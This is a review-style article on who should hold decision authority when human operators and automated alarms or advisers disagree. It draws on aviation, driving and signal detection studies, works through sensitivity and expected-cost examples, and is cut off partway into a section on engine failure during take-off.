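# Allocating decision authority between human operators and automated advisers when alerts conflict

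## Who decides when an alert and an operator disagree

Decision authority is the right to decide what happens when a human operator and a machine disagree. The question of who holds it arises wherever people use automatic warnings to help run a hazardous process, as in cockpits, air traffic control rooms, hospitals, cars and power stations. The operator is the person who controls or supervises the process. The automated adviser is any system that warns, diagnoses or recommends, from a simple alarm to an AI model that proposes a treatment. An alert is the adviser's signal that a condition needs attention or action. An operator who acts against an alert overrides it, and in some systems the machine can override the operator.

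Disagreements take three forms. An alert can contradict the operator's judgement, as when an engine-failure warning sounds during the take-off run and the pilot, who feels no loss of thrust, suspects the sensor. An alert can contradict another person's instruction, as when a collision-avoidance system issues a climb instruction while the air traffic controller orders a descent, as happened before two aircraft collided over Überlingen in 2002. An alert can also contradict another alert, as when a stall warning and an overspeed warning sound together and the pilot would have to speed up to correct one and slow down to correct the other.

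The operator has different evidence in each kind of conflict. A pilot who doubts an engine warning can check the engine instruments. A pilot whose controller contradicts a cockpit warning cannot see the controller's screen, and the controller may not know what the warning called for. A pilot with two contradictory warnings can usually tell that at least one is false, but not which.

### What an alert can get wrong

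An alarm can miss a real event, or it can give a false alarm by sounding when there is no event. Designers balance these errors by setting the threshold, the strength of evidence at which the alarm sounds. A lower threshold catches more real events but causes more false alarms. Designers in most fields favor a low threshold because they fear the consequences of a miss, according to *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms*. The paper also distinguishes false alarms from nuisance alarms, which report something true but useless in context, such as a small fluctuation in a reading.

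An alert's value to an operator also depends on the base rate, which is how often the event occurs among all cases. Suppose an alarm catches 99 of every 100 real events and sounds wrongly in 1 of every 100 cases without one. If the event occurs once in 1,000 cases, then 100,000 cases include 100 real events, and the alarm catches 99 of them. It also sounds in 999 of the 99,900 other cases. Only 99 of the 1,098 alerts, or 9 percent, point to a real event. That share is the positive predictive value. If the event occurs once in ten cases, the same alarm has a positive predictive value of 92 percent.

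In the first setting, an operator who dismisses every alert will be right ten times out of eleven but will miss a real event the other time. The absence of an alert is far more reliable, since one of the 98,902 cases without an alert involves a real event.

Operators should therefore respond differently to an alert and to its absence, and the engineer Joachim Meyer named the two responses. Compliance is acting as an alert directs when it sounds, and reliance is assuming that all is well when it is silent. The distinction came out of an experiment reported in Meyer (2001), *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*. Students made visual judgements in a simulated production task with the help of a warning indicator, and Meyer varied how informative the indicator was. The students partly adjusted to its validity, but they kept responding to worthless warnings throughout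 the experiment, and found them especially hard to ignore when the warning was part of the display they were judging. Meyer later based a general account of warnings on the two responses in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*.

Accidents can happen when operators rely on an alert that fails to sound. In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, Billings (1991) of NASA discussed two American airline accidents, at Detroit and Dallas, in which the crews apparently skipped the required configuration check before take-off and the automatic warning did not sound. The designers had meant the warning as a backup, but Billings suspected that crews had come to treat such devices as their main safeguard after long dependable service.

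False alarms make operators less likely to comply with alerts, though the evidence on how much is mixed. Some simulator studies found that drivers responded less to collision warnings as reliability fell. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver*, participants ignored the warning sounds at both high and low reliability once the researchers added false alarms to the misses.

Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley named the two general failures in 1997. Misuse is relying on automation more than its accuracy warrants. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, for instance by switching off an alarm that has given false alerts. Observers can count how often operators comply or rely but must infer trust, so the two behaviours are useful to anyone checking a system. However, *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* cautions that an unusual amount of either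 may indicate misuse or disuse. Ignoring nine alerts in ten may be sensible with one alarm and disuse with another, depending on the alarm's accuracy and the consequences of a miss.

An operator with her own information acts as a second detector alongside the alarm. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, worked out how she should combine that information with the alert. She should need less evidence of her own to act when the alert sounds, and more when it stays silent. How much she should adjust depends on how well the alert separates real events from non-events. In experiments, people usually adjust too little. If she gives even a valid alert the wrong weight, the pair can perform worse than the better of the two would alone, whether that is a skilled operator or a very accurate detector.

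### How authority can be divided

Many arrangements lie between an operator who does everything and a machine that does everything. The best-known scale for ordering them comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. In *Adaptive Automation*, Inagaki (2003) gives a simplified version of the scale and marks the point where the human no longer has the final say.

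| Level | What the machine does | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the operator does it all | Operator |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Operator |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Operator |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Operator |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the operator approves | Operator |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the operator vetoes it within a set time | Machine, unless the operator is quick enough |
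| 7 | Acts, then always informs the operator | Machine |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the operator only on request | Machine |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the operator only if its program calls for it | Machine |
| 10 | Acts alone and ignores the operator | Machine |

Decision authority shifts from the operator to the machine between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 the machine waits for the operator to act, but at level 6 it proceeds if she does nothing, so an operator who is busy, confused or unconscious has in practice consented.

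Aviation has systems that only advise the pilot and systems that can also take control. Inagaki placed TCAS, the airliner's collision-avoidance system, at level 4. A voice calls "climb, climb, climb", and the pilots should begin the manoeuvre within five seconds, but they may disregard the advice if they are certain it is wrong. Inagaki placed a ground-collision system for combat aircraft at level 6. It first gives a pull-up warning, and if the pilot does not respond, the computer takes control and flies the manoeuvre.

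A single level of automation cannot show that a machine may do much at one stage of a task and little at another. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore distinguished four functions that designers can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

Even gathering information involves authority. If an engine catches fire during take-off, the warning system may hold back the fire bell until the aircraft reaches, say, 400 feet, or until about 25 seconds after it passes the speed at which the crew is committed to flying. The designers decided in advance that the crew is better off not knowing yet. An enhanced ground-proximity warning system analyses information by combining the aircraft's position, altitude and flight path with a terrain database, and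 colours the high ground on the pilots' map. TCAS chooses a manoeuvre, but the pilots fly it.

The 1995 crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, shows why authority over the fourth function should be decided separately. The pilots responded immediately to a ground-proximity alert but did not retract the speed brake they had extended earlier to descend. Inagaki argues that automatically retracting the brake when the pilots applied full thrust could have prevented the crash. This would have happened without the pilots' approval, but it would have supported their decision to climb.

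The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) based the permissible level of automation for choosing an action on the uncertainty and risk of the outcome. A machine may hand an aircraft over to the next controller because the consequences are predictable. The outcome is less certain when a machine sends an instruction to an aircraft, because the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow it incorrectly. The Council also cautioned that the levels are qualitative and relative, so a system at level 8 is not twice as automated as one at level 4.

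### Why the human usually has the final say

The operator usually has final authority by default. This default is stated most clearly in human-centred automation, the doctrine that automation should cooperate with human operators and leave them in command. Billings set out the doctrine as an axiom for aircraft and gave two reasons. First, American regulations hold the pilot in command responsible for the safety of the flight and give that pilot essentially unlimited authority to secure it. Second, aircraft and their automation fail in ways that no designer foresaw, such as the catastrophic engine failure of a United Airlines DC-10 at Sioux City in 1989, and people can reason through situations that nobody programmed for.

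Billings derived several conditions from the axiom, and without them an operator has the final say in name only. To command, an operator must be involved, and to be involved, she must be informed. She must be able to monitor the automation, which must behave predictably enough for her to notice when it fails. Because people fail too, the automation must also monitor her. Each also needs information about the other's intentions.

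*Development of a framework of human-centered automation for the nuclear industry* applied the doctrine to power plants. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, included it in a 2003 design standard that forbids automated systems to remove the user from command. The standard gives the same reasons as Billings, that the user is ultimately responsible and that automation can fail. But it makes an exception. Automation should not be able to veto a user's action and leave no means of override, "unless there is not enough time for the user to make a decision".

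That exception exposes a weakness in the default, because being responsible for the result does not make a person more likely to be right. The argument from unforeseen failure is stronger, but it applies best to unfamiliar situations in which the operator has time to think. Many alerts concern familiar dangers and leave only seconds to respond. Inagaki cites the engineer William Rouse's observation that people most need an aid when they have the least attention to give it. Inagaki's own mathematical analysis of engine failure during take-off found that neither the pilot nor the computer should hold authority in every case.

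In 1991, Billings also assumed that computers could learn from experience only in narrow, well-understood domains. AI advisers have since weakened that assumption, but the case for a human check remains because they can also fail in new ways.

### Why a list of strengths cannot settle a case

An older idea was to give each job to a person or a machine, depending on which does it better. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air navigation and traffic control that contained eleven statements comparing the two, now known as the Fitts list. According to the list, people are better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling what is relevant, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement. Machines are better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly and precisely, repeating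 routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively, and doing many things at once.

Taken literally, the Fitts list assumes that people and machines have stable strengths, that one can compare them function by function, and that a function can move from one to the other without changing the rest of the work. Fitts and his co-authors were more careful than many of their readers. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) points out that they spoke of "present-day machines" and warned that nobody could foresee what machines might later do. They also saw that a real comparison would need a research programme to measure human and machine performance on actual tasks, as Jamieson and Skraaning recall.

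The sharpest critics reject the whole exercise. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, whose title plays on "men are better at, machines are better at", Dekker and Woods (2002) argue that automation transforms the work it enters and forces people to adapt their skills and routines. A pilot who supervises a warning system does a different job from one who watches the instruments unaided, so we can learn little about the first pilot by measuring the second. De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a scientific theory. They argue that it captures the main regularity of automation, that people automate what machines do better, and that its simplicity is a merit. But they defend it as an explanation of allocations already made and do not recommend it as a guide to engineering decisions, which puts them close to the critics on that point.

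When an operator and an alert disagree, the list fails for a simpler reason, which is that it compares people and machines only in general. Even if people exercise better judgement than machines, this operator, at the end of a night shift, may not be able to see the fault that the sensor has picked up. The list also omits the base rate, and the alarm in the earlier example was right 9 percent of the time in one workplace and 92 percent in another. It leaves out the consequences of each error and the time left to act.

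### The order of the work

To settle in advance who decides, an organisation must first measure what its own operators and its own adviser can each detect under working conditions. It can then choose who decides based on those measurements, the harm that errors would cause and the time available. It should test that choice, because a right to override is worth having only if overrides improve decisions on balance. Next, it should set the alert thresholds, which determine how many alerts the operator must face and how many of them warrant a response.

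The next step is to write rules for conflicts that an operator cannot resolve alone in the moment, either between an alert and another person's instruction or between two alerts. The display has to fit these rules, so an operator with authority to reject advice needs to see the grounds for it in time to use them. Operators then need protection against over-reliance, so that they can still check the adviser's judgement against their own, and preparation for when the machine hands back control. Auditing comes last and continues for as long as the system is in use, because base rates, equipment and habits change over time.

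## Estimating what the operator and the alert can each detect

The share of correct calls is a poor measure of how well an operator or an alarm detects faults. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 cases, an alarm that never sounds is right 99.9 percent of the time. The share of faults caught is no better on its own, since an alarm that always sounds catches all of them. Both measures mix up how well a detector tells faults from normal cases with how readily it reports a fault. Signal detection theory measures the two separately, and it uses the same calculation for people and machines, so both can be compared on one scale.

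### Sensitivity and the threshold

An operator may judge from vibration whether a pump bearing is failing. Healthy bearings vibrate too, some more than others, so their readings spread around an average. Failing bearings produce a similar spread around a higher average. The simplest version of the theory treats both spreads as normal, bell-shaped distributions of equal width. Where they overlap, a reading could have come from either kind of bearing.

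Sensitivity, written d′ and read "d prime", is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. At a d′ of 0, the distributions coincide and the operator can only guess. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, describe a d′ of 5 as near-perfect performance. The operator's threshold is the reading above which she calls the bearing faulty, and moving it does not change her d′.

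Often the evidence is only an impression in the operator's mind, and nobody can plot its distributions. Two rates are enough to recover d′. The hit rate is the share of real events that she flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-events that she flags. A table of the normal distribution turns each rate into a z-score, a number of standard deviations: 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1 and 16 percent about −1. Then

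d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

An alarm that detects 79 percent of events and sounds in 42 percent of non-events has a d′ of 0.8 − (−0.2), or 1.0. The alarm in the earlier example has a d′ of 4.65 in both workplaces, although its positive predictive value differs greatly between them.

### One threshold for an alert, another for silence

The best threshold depends on how likely an event is and on how much harm each error does. Let p be the probability of an event before the operator looks, and let U be the harm from a false alarm divided by the harm from a miss. Acting is worthwhile when the odds of an event exceed U.

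Her evidence changes those odds. Each reading has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that reading is with an event than without one. By Bayes' theorem, the odds after she sees the reading equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. She should therefore act when the likelihood ratio exceeds

β = U × (1 − p) / p

An alert is one more piece of evidence, and Bayes' theorem handles it in the same way. If the alarm has hit rate H and false-alarm rate F, an alert multiplies the odds of an event by H/F, and silence multiplies them by (1 − H)/(1 − F). When the odds go up, the operator needs less evidence of her own, so the two thresholds are

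β after an alert = β × F / H

β after silence = β × (1 − F) / (1 − H)

If an alarm is better than chance, H is larger than F, so the first threshold is lower than the one she would use alone and the second is higher.

Meyer and Kuchar work through a case in which operator and alarm both have a d′ of 1, an event is as likely as not, and a false alarm is half as bad as a miss. Without the alarm, the operator's threshold, β, is 0.5. Dividing the natural logarithm of β by the operator's d′ puts the threshold at −0.693 on the scale of evidence, where zero is midway between the averages for events and non-events. The alarm catches 79 percent of events and sounds in 42 percent of non-events, so an alert lowers β to 0.27 and silence raises it to 1.37. The rates in the table follow from these thresholds.

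| Situation | Best threshold | Events she flags | Non-events she flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm installed | −0.693 | 88% | 58% |
| Alarm sounds | −1.321 | 97% | 79% |
| Alarm stays silent | 0.313 | 57% | 21% |
| Alarm installed, all cases together | – | 88% | 45% |

The threshold of −1.321 is well below −0.5, the average reading for a non-event, because misses are the worse error here and the alert has raised the odds of an event from even to nearly two to one. Over all cases, the operator catches as many events as she did without the alert, so the alert's only benefit is that she raises fewer false alarms.

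On the logarithmic scale, the best distance between the two thresholds depends only on the alarm's hit and false-alarm rates. The operator's skill and the costs of error move both thresholds but do not change the distance between them. The best distance is zero for a worthless alarm and infinite for a perfect one, since the operator should always act on a perfect alarm's alert and never act without one. Researchers can compare the best distance with the one people use.

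### How much a pair can gain

Combining the two rates in the last row of the table gives the pair a joint d′ of about 1.3, against 1 for either alone. Meyer and Kuchar repeated the calculation for many combinations, each time searching for the alarm threshold that served the pair best. They then fitted a formula that approximates the best joint sensitivity from the operator's d′H and the adviser's d′A:

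joint d′ ≈ √(d′H² + d′A² − 0.3 d′H d′A)

The last term accounts for the information lost by using a yes-or-no alert. If the adviser passed on its full evidence, only the first two terms would apply, and two detectors with a d′ of 1 each could together reach 1.41. An alert shows only which side of its threshold the evidence fell on, so the operator gets the same alert for a reading just over the threshold as for one far beyond it.

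Unequal partners gain much less. When an operator with a d′ of 1 works with an adviser at 2, the best computed result is about 2.06, hardly better than the adviser alone. With an adviser at 0.5, the same operator's result is about 1.08. Two detectors of similar quality can correct each other because either may well be right when they disagree. If one is far better, most disagreements are the weaker one's mistakes, so combining them adds little to the better one's performance. The formula is rough at the extremes. When one d′ is less than three-tenths of the other, it gives a joint value below that of the better detector, which cannot be the best possible, so the larger d′ is the safer estimate.

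All these figures assume that, for any given state of the world, the operator's errors are unrelated to the adviser's. But both often depend on the same sensor or image. In the extreme case, an operator who has already correctly read the gauge that triggers the alarm learns nothing from the alert, and if the gauge is faulty, both will be wrong. Elvers and ElRif (1997), in *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, tested this by giving a person and an automatic alarm separate, partly shared or fully shared information while the person also did an easy or hard tracking task. Their joint sensitivity fell as they shared more information. Meyer and Kuchar therefore consider their own estimates probably too high.

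An organisation can look for shared errors in its test records. If the operator and the alarm each miss 20 percent of events independently, both should miss the same event about 4 percent of the time. If both miss the same event 12 percent of the time, they tend to miss the same events, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

### What people do with the alert

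Psychologists call people's tendency to adjust their thresholds too little "sluggish beta". They documented it in unaided tasks, such as industrial inspection, before they studied it with alerts. Meyer and Kuchar review several tests with alerts. In three experiments by J. D. Ingleby (1974), participants listened for a sound while a light indicated whether it was likely. Most gave the light too little weight, except when it was very accurate. Participants then seemed to stop listening closely, although the sound alone was still a better guide than the light.

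G. A. Murrell (1977) asked participants to find a longer line among 16 lines arranged in four groups. A visual cue indicated either that a long line might be present or which group it was in. Murrell also varied how accurate the cue was and how readily it appeared. Participants set different thresholds for positive and negative cues, but the difference was smaller than the cue warranted. They benefited from the cue only when it gave a location.

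In a later study, *Mental effort in binary categorization aided by binary cues*, Botzer, Meyer and Parmet (2013) had participants judge items as intact or faulty from their lighter and darker areas. Cues of medium or high accuracy were available in half of the blocks, and the experimenters varied the effort required by reducing the contrast. Participants followed the more accurate cues more closely, but again not closely enough, and they did not rely more on the cues when the contrast was reduced.

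The evidence about worthless alerts is less consistent. In Meyer's simulated production task, a red or green light accompanied the reading that participants used to decide whether to produce. Maltz and Meyer (2001), in *Use of warnings in an attentionally demanding detection task*, also varied the light's accuracy and how often it was red. Meyer and Kuchar report that participants in both studies still responded to lights that carried no information. But Maltz and Meyer themselves report that participants tended to ignore worthless and weak cues and used only highly accurate ones, although the presence of cues still changed how much risk they took.

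Underweighting a good adviser leads to measurably worse decisions. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, had 60 students sort rectangles into a longer and a shorter type. They varied how much the two types overlapped, giving half the students a d′ of 1 and the other half a d′ of 2.3. Each student worked with both a weak and a strong adviser. The gap in the table is the difference between the thresholds students used after a red signal and after a green one.

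| Student's d′ | Adviser's d′ | Best joint d′ | Achieved joint d′ | Best gap | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

A student and adviser together beat the better of the two only when they were equally good. Weak students with a strong adviser used about half the gap they should have, and would have done better by relying on the light alone. Skilled students with a weak adviser also fell short, but their gap was exactly right, so misjudging the adviser on average cannot explain their loss. Douer and Meyer set the students' d′ through the stimuli, so one possible explanation is that these students read the rectangles less precisely than the design assumed.

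Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, first measured how well 80 students sorted products by the length of bars when working alone. Their average sensitivity (d′) was 1.8. Half of them then worked with an adviser that had a d′ of 2.6, but without feedback their joint d′ was only 2.0. When the experimenters told students after each decision whether they had been right, the joint d′ reached 2.5, slightly below the adviser alone. The other half had an adviser with a d′ of 1.05, and their joint d′ fell to 1.6 with or without feedback.

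By Meyer and Kuchar's formula, an ideal user would have gained a little from the weak adviser, reaching a sensitivity of about 1.9, although Wiczorek and Meyer conclude that students should have ignored it. The formulas for the two thresholds imply a best gap of about 0.9, and the students' average gaps were 0.7 without feedback and 1.1 with it, so they did not clearly give the adviser too much weight. Something else must have lowered their sensitivity when they had its help. They may have looked less carefully, tired over 200 trials, or changed their thresholds from one trial to the next. Some students' gaps may also have been too large and others' too small, which the averages would not show.

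Telling people how accurate the adviser is does not solve the problem either. In three experiments by Bartlett and McCarley, a total of 113 participants judged whether images contained more orange or more blue dots, knowing that their adviser was right 93 percent of the time. Its help raised their d′ by about 0.5, but optimal thresholds would have added roughly another 0.7. Even always deferring to whichever partner was better would have raised d′ by 0.2 to 0.4 over what they achieved, although in the third experiment that difference fell just short of the researchers' statistical standard.

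*Leaving money on the table* (2025) reports an experiment with 127 people in which aided performance fell furthest short of the optimum when the adviser was most reliable and when the task was hardest. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* nevertheless found clear benefits from automated cues in difficult tasks. The two results are compatible because an operator who struggles alone has more to gain, and can improve a good deal while still wasting much of the help. The shortfall also appears outside abstract tasks. In *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues reanalysed five experiments and found that people assisted by face-matching software consistently did worse than the software alone.

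### Getting the estimates in practice

The operator's d′ has to come from trials without the adviser, because aided trials mix her skill with the adviser's. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants' d′ was highest when the computer's prompt was correct, lower with no prompt and lowest when the prompt was wrong.

One unaided session at the start is not enough to estimate what operators can detect alone, because people improve with practice. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler alternated unaided and aided blocks while 60 students searched blurred images for the digit 3. In the groups with weaker cues, d′ rose from 0.98 in the first block to 1.41 in the third, both unaided, and was 1.46 in the fourth, with cues. Comparing only the first and last blocks would have attributed to the cues an improvement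 that came almost entirely from practice.

Compliance and reliance can be measured from the same baseline. Compliance is how far the threshold drops from its unaided position when the alert sounds, and reliance is how far it rises when the alert stays silent. The threshold in each condition is minus half the sum of the two z-scores. Wiczorek and colleagues used these measures to show that false alarms can also reduce reliance. When only 75 percent of the red signals were correct, students gave no weight to the green ones, although 90 percent of those were correct.

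Each group of operators needs its own estimates, because an average over all staff can hide differences between groups. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, certified screeners scored 2.31 on detection and novices scored 1.32. The same automated aid improved the novices' performance but made no detectable difference to the screeners' performance. The difference between these two effects narrowly missed statistical significance.

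Rare events are the main practical obstacle to estimating d′. If an operator faces ten real events and catches nine instead of eight, her estimated d′ rises by 0.44, which is more than the gain from pairing two detectors with a d′ of 1. A perfect record has to be corrected before d′ can be calculated, because the z-score of 100 percent is infinite. Bartlett and McCarley added half a case to each count of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* used another common rule, which replaces a perfect rate over n trials with (n − 0.5)/n. Under that rule, ten hits out of ten contribute 1.64 to d′ and a hundred out of a hundred contribute 2.58, so a short test cannot show that a detector is very good.

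Most organisations will therefore have to stage events, in a simulator or by inserting test cases into ordinary work. If the staged events are as hard to notice as real ones, the operator's d′ should carry over to real work, but the threshold may not, because people who expect an event in every second trial will report one more readily than people who see one a year. Figures for the adviser are easier to obtain because engineers can replay thousands of recorded cases through it.

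Every estimate also depends on a record of what really happened, and when events are rare, even small errors in that record greatly distort the estimate. An operator who catches 90 percent of events and wrongly flags 10 percent of other cases has a d′ of 2.6. If one case in 100 is a real event and the record wrongly lists 1 percent of the non-events as events, about half of the listed events are not real. The operator correctly leaves most of these unflagged, but they count as misses, so her measured d′ drops to 1.3.

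Investigators introduce a different bias when they check only the cases that the operator or the alarm flagged. Events that both missed are never recorded, so both hit rates look too high. Checking a random sample of unflagged cases as well corrects this. The people who decide what happened should not know whether the alarm sounded, or their verdicts will tend to favour it.

### Where the model stops

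Meyer and Kuchar assume that an alert leaves the operator's own sensitivity unchanged. Ingleby's listeners are a counterexample, since they seem to have stopped paying attention once the light was good enough. Other data that Meyer and Kuchar cite suggest that people may look more carefully after an alert. The model also assumes that events are independent, although one fault in a plant can set off dozens of alarms, and that operator and organisation weigh errors alike. An operator who expects blame for a miss but none for a needless shutdown will set a lower threshold for shutting down, which measuring d′ will not show. Most of the experiments are also limited because they tested students on hundreds of similar trials in which an event occurred about half the time.

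The calculation of joint sensitivity leaves out workload. An adviser that adds nothing to joint sensitivity may still be worth having if it frees the operator from watching a dial so she can attend to something else. Frequent interruptions may also harm the rest of her work, even when the adviser improves the calculated result. Experienced operators use alarms for purposes other than detection, such as keeping track of what a process is doing. Meyer and Kuchar still want designers to state the benefit they expect and demonstrate it, and to think hard before installing an adviser that shows neither better detection nor any other gain.

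## Choosing who decides by cost and time

Once an organisation has measured how often its operator and its adviser miss events and raise false alarms, it can estimate how much harm would follow if either of them decided alone. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, turned this comparison into a criterion for choosing between a person and a machine. It requires the miss rate and false-alarm rate of each, the base rate, and the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions. In its simplest form,

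expected cost per case = p × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm

where p is the base rate. The cost of a miss is how much worse it is to miss an event than to catch it. The cost of a false alarm is how much worse it is to act needlessly than to leave a normal case alone. Defined this way, the costs already include the benefits of correct decisions, and whoever has the lower expected cost should decide.

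### A worked example

Suppose 1 percent of cases contain a fault. An operator misses 20 percent of the faults and raises a false alarm in 2 percent of normal cases. A machine misses only 5 percent of the faults but raises a false alarm in 10 percent of normal cases. If a false alarm costs one unit and a miss costs R units, then

operator's cost = 0.01 × 0.20 × R + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.002R + 0.0198

machine's cost = 0.01 × 0.05 × R + 0.99 × 0.10 = 0.0005R + 0.099

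The two costs are equal when R is 52.8, so the machine does better than the operator only if a miss costs more than about 53 false alarms. This threshold is high, even though the machine catches many more faults, because normal cases outnumber faults by 99 to 1 and the machine's extra false alarms add up. If 10 percent of cases contained a fault, the threshold would fall to about 5.

The organisation can also use both verdicts. If the operator's errors are independent of the machine's, 100,000 cases divide as follows.

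| Who flags the case | Faults | Normal cases | Chance of a fault | Acting is worthwhile if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 760 | 198 | 79% | 0.3 false alarms |
| Operator only | 40 | 1,782 | 2.2% | 45 false alarms |
| Machine only | 190 | 9,702 | 1.9% | 51 false alarms |
| Neither | 10 | 87,318 | 0.01% | 8,732 false alarms |

The last column is the number of normal cases divided by the number of faults. When the machine warns and the operator sees nothing, a fault is only about 2 percent likely. Acting on the warning is still right if a missed fault costs as much as 100 false alarms. Over 100 such cases, acting every time costs about 98 units in needless interventions, where one unit is the cost of a false alarm. Ignoring every alert would be correct about 98 times, but the missed faults would cost about 192 units.

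The table leads to two further rules, which are to act if either warns and to act only if both agree.

| Rule | Faults missed | Normal cases acted on | Cost if a miss costs 20 false alarms | Cost if a miss costs 100 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator decides alone | 20% | 2% | 0.060 | 0.220 |
| Machine decides alone | 5% | 10% | 0.109 | 0.149 |
| Act if either warns | 1% | 11.8% | 0.119 | 0.127 |
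| Act only if both agree | 24% | 0.2% | 0.050 | 0.242 |

At a ratio of 100, acting when either one warns costs least. At 20, waiting for both to agree costs least. Following the operator alone is best only at ratios between about 45 and 51. Following the machine alone is never best, because any ratio high enough to justify acting on the machine's lone alert also justifies acting on the operator's lone warning, which is slightly more likely to be right.

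Each rule divides authority between the operator and the machine. If either warning is enough, the operator can start the action herself but cannot stop the machine from starting it. If both must agree, either can block the action. The rules treat the operator's judgement as a yes or no, so an operator who also weighed the strength of her evidence could do better, up to the limit set by the pair's joint sensitivity.

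An organisation can seldom say exactly how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. In this example, it only needs to know whether the number is well below 45 or well above 51.

### When errors overlap or values differ

Acting on either warning works well in the example because the operator and the machine rarely miss the same fault. If their errors are independent, both miss only 1 percent of all faults (20 percent of 5 percent). If the share missed by both were above 3.2 percent, and their false alarms remained independent, the machine alone would be cheaper at a ratio of 100. If the operator missed every fault that the machine misses, all the warnings she alone gives would be false, and acting on them would only add to the cost.

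Shared false alarms similarly weaken the rule that both must agree. If their errors are independent, the operator and the adviser both raise a false alarm in only 0.2 percent of normal cases. If that share rose above 1.2 percent, perhaps because both relied on the same faulty sensor, letting the operator decide alone would have a lower cost at a ratio of 20.

Operators and designers may also weigh misses and false alarms differently. Suppose the designer considers a miss as bad as 100 false alarms, while the operator, who has to explain every needless shutdown to her manager, treats it as only as bad as 20. Both may accept that a lone machine alert has a 2 percent chance of being real and still disagree about what to do. Such alerts occur in almost 10 percent of cases. If the designer's figure is right and the operator waits for agreement before acting, the expected loss nearly doubles, from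 0.127 to 0.242. More accurate sensors would make such disagreements rarer but would not resolve them. The organisation has to decide how many false alarms a miss is equivalent to before it assigns authority, and then judge operators by the same standard.

The criterion also equates a single disaster with a large enough number of small losses. Organisations that could not survive the disaster may prefer a rule that limits the worst outcome, even if average losses are higher. Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria other than expected value.

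### Warning the operator or acting for her

The calculation so far assumes that a decision takes effect at once, but an operator needs time to notice an alert, understand it and respond. A correct decision made too late may be worth no more than a wrong one. Suppose an operator with enough time is right in 97 percent of cases and a machine in 92 percent. If late decisions count as wrong, the operator loses her advantage once she is late in more than about 5 percent of cases.

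The time available differs greatly between systems. *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety* (Inagaki, 2005) puts a collision-avoidance instruction at 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach of two aircraft, and a ground-proximity warning at 20 to 30 seconds before impact. A collision warning in a car may come only a few seconds ahead, and the driver may have had no training in how to respond.

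Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, compared a machine that warns with one that acts. In their main example, the car ahead brakes hard and the driver behind does not react. The machine has to recognise the danger and also recognise that the driver is doing nothing about it. If those two judgements fail independently, the chance that a warning prevents the accident is

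P(machine recognises the danger) × P(machine recognises the driver's inaction) × P(driver responds to the warning in time)

The chance that a warning prevents an accident is the product of three probabilities, and automatic braking removes the last one. If the probabilities are 95, 99 and 80 percent, a warning prevents 75 percent of the accidents and automatic braking prevents 94 percent.

An automated system will classify a safe situation as dangerous equally often whether it warns the driver or brakes automatically. A needless warning annoys the driver and weakens her trust, while needless emergency braking may cause the car behind to hit her. Automatic braking therefore has to meet a stricter standard for false alarms, which it can do by collecting more information before it starts. Delaying a warning makes it less useful because the driver has less time to respond, but automatic braking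 can start later because it doesn't require the driver to react.

Inagaki and Sheridan also considered a driver who starts to change lanes without noticing a faster car coming up behind. The machine could warn her, block the steering completely, or stiffen the wheel but still let her push through. Complete blocking prevents the most accidents, but when the machine is wrong, it also prevents a safe manoeuvre. In driving-simulator experiments by Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept complete blocking, although it prevented more accidents than warnings did. The machine in those experiments never made a mistake, so fear of its errors probably doesn't explain their reluctance. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, but may resist one that stops them from doing what they want. Stiffening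 the wheel is a compromise because the driver can still take back authority.

### An engine failure during take-off

Inagaki applied the same reasoning to a decision that airline pilots must make within seconds. If an engine fails during the take-off run, the standard rule is to abort if the aircraft is below V1, the take-off decision speed, and otherwise to take off and then make an emergency landing. V1 varies with the aircraft's weight, the runway and the conditions.

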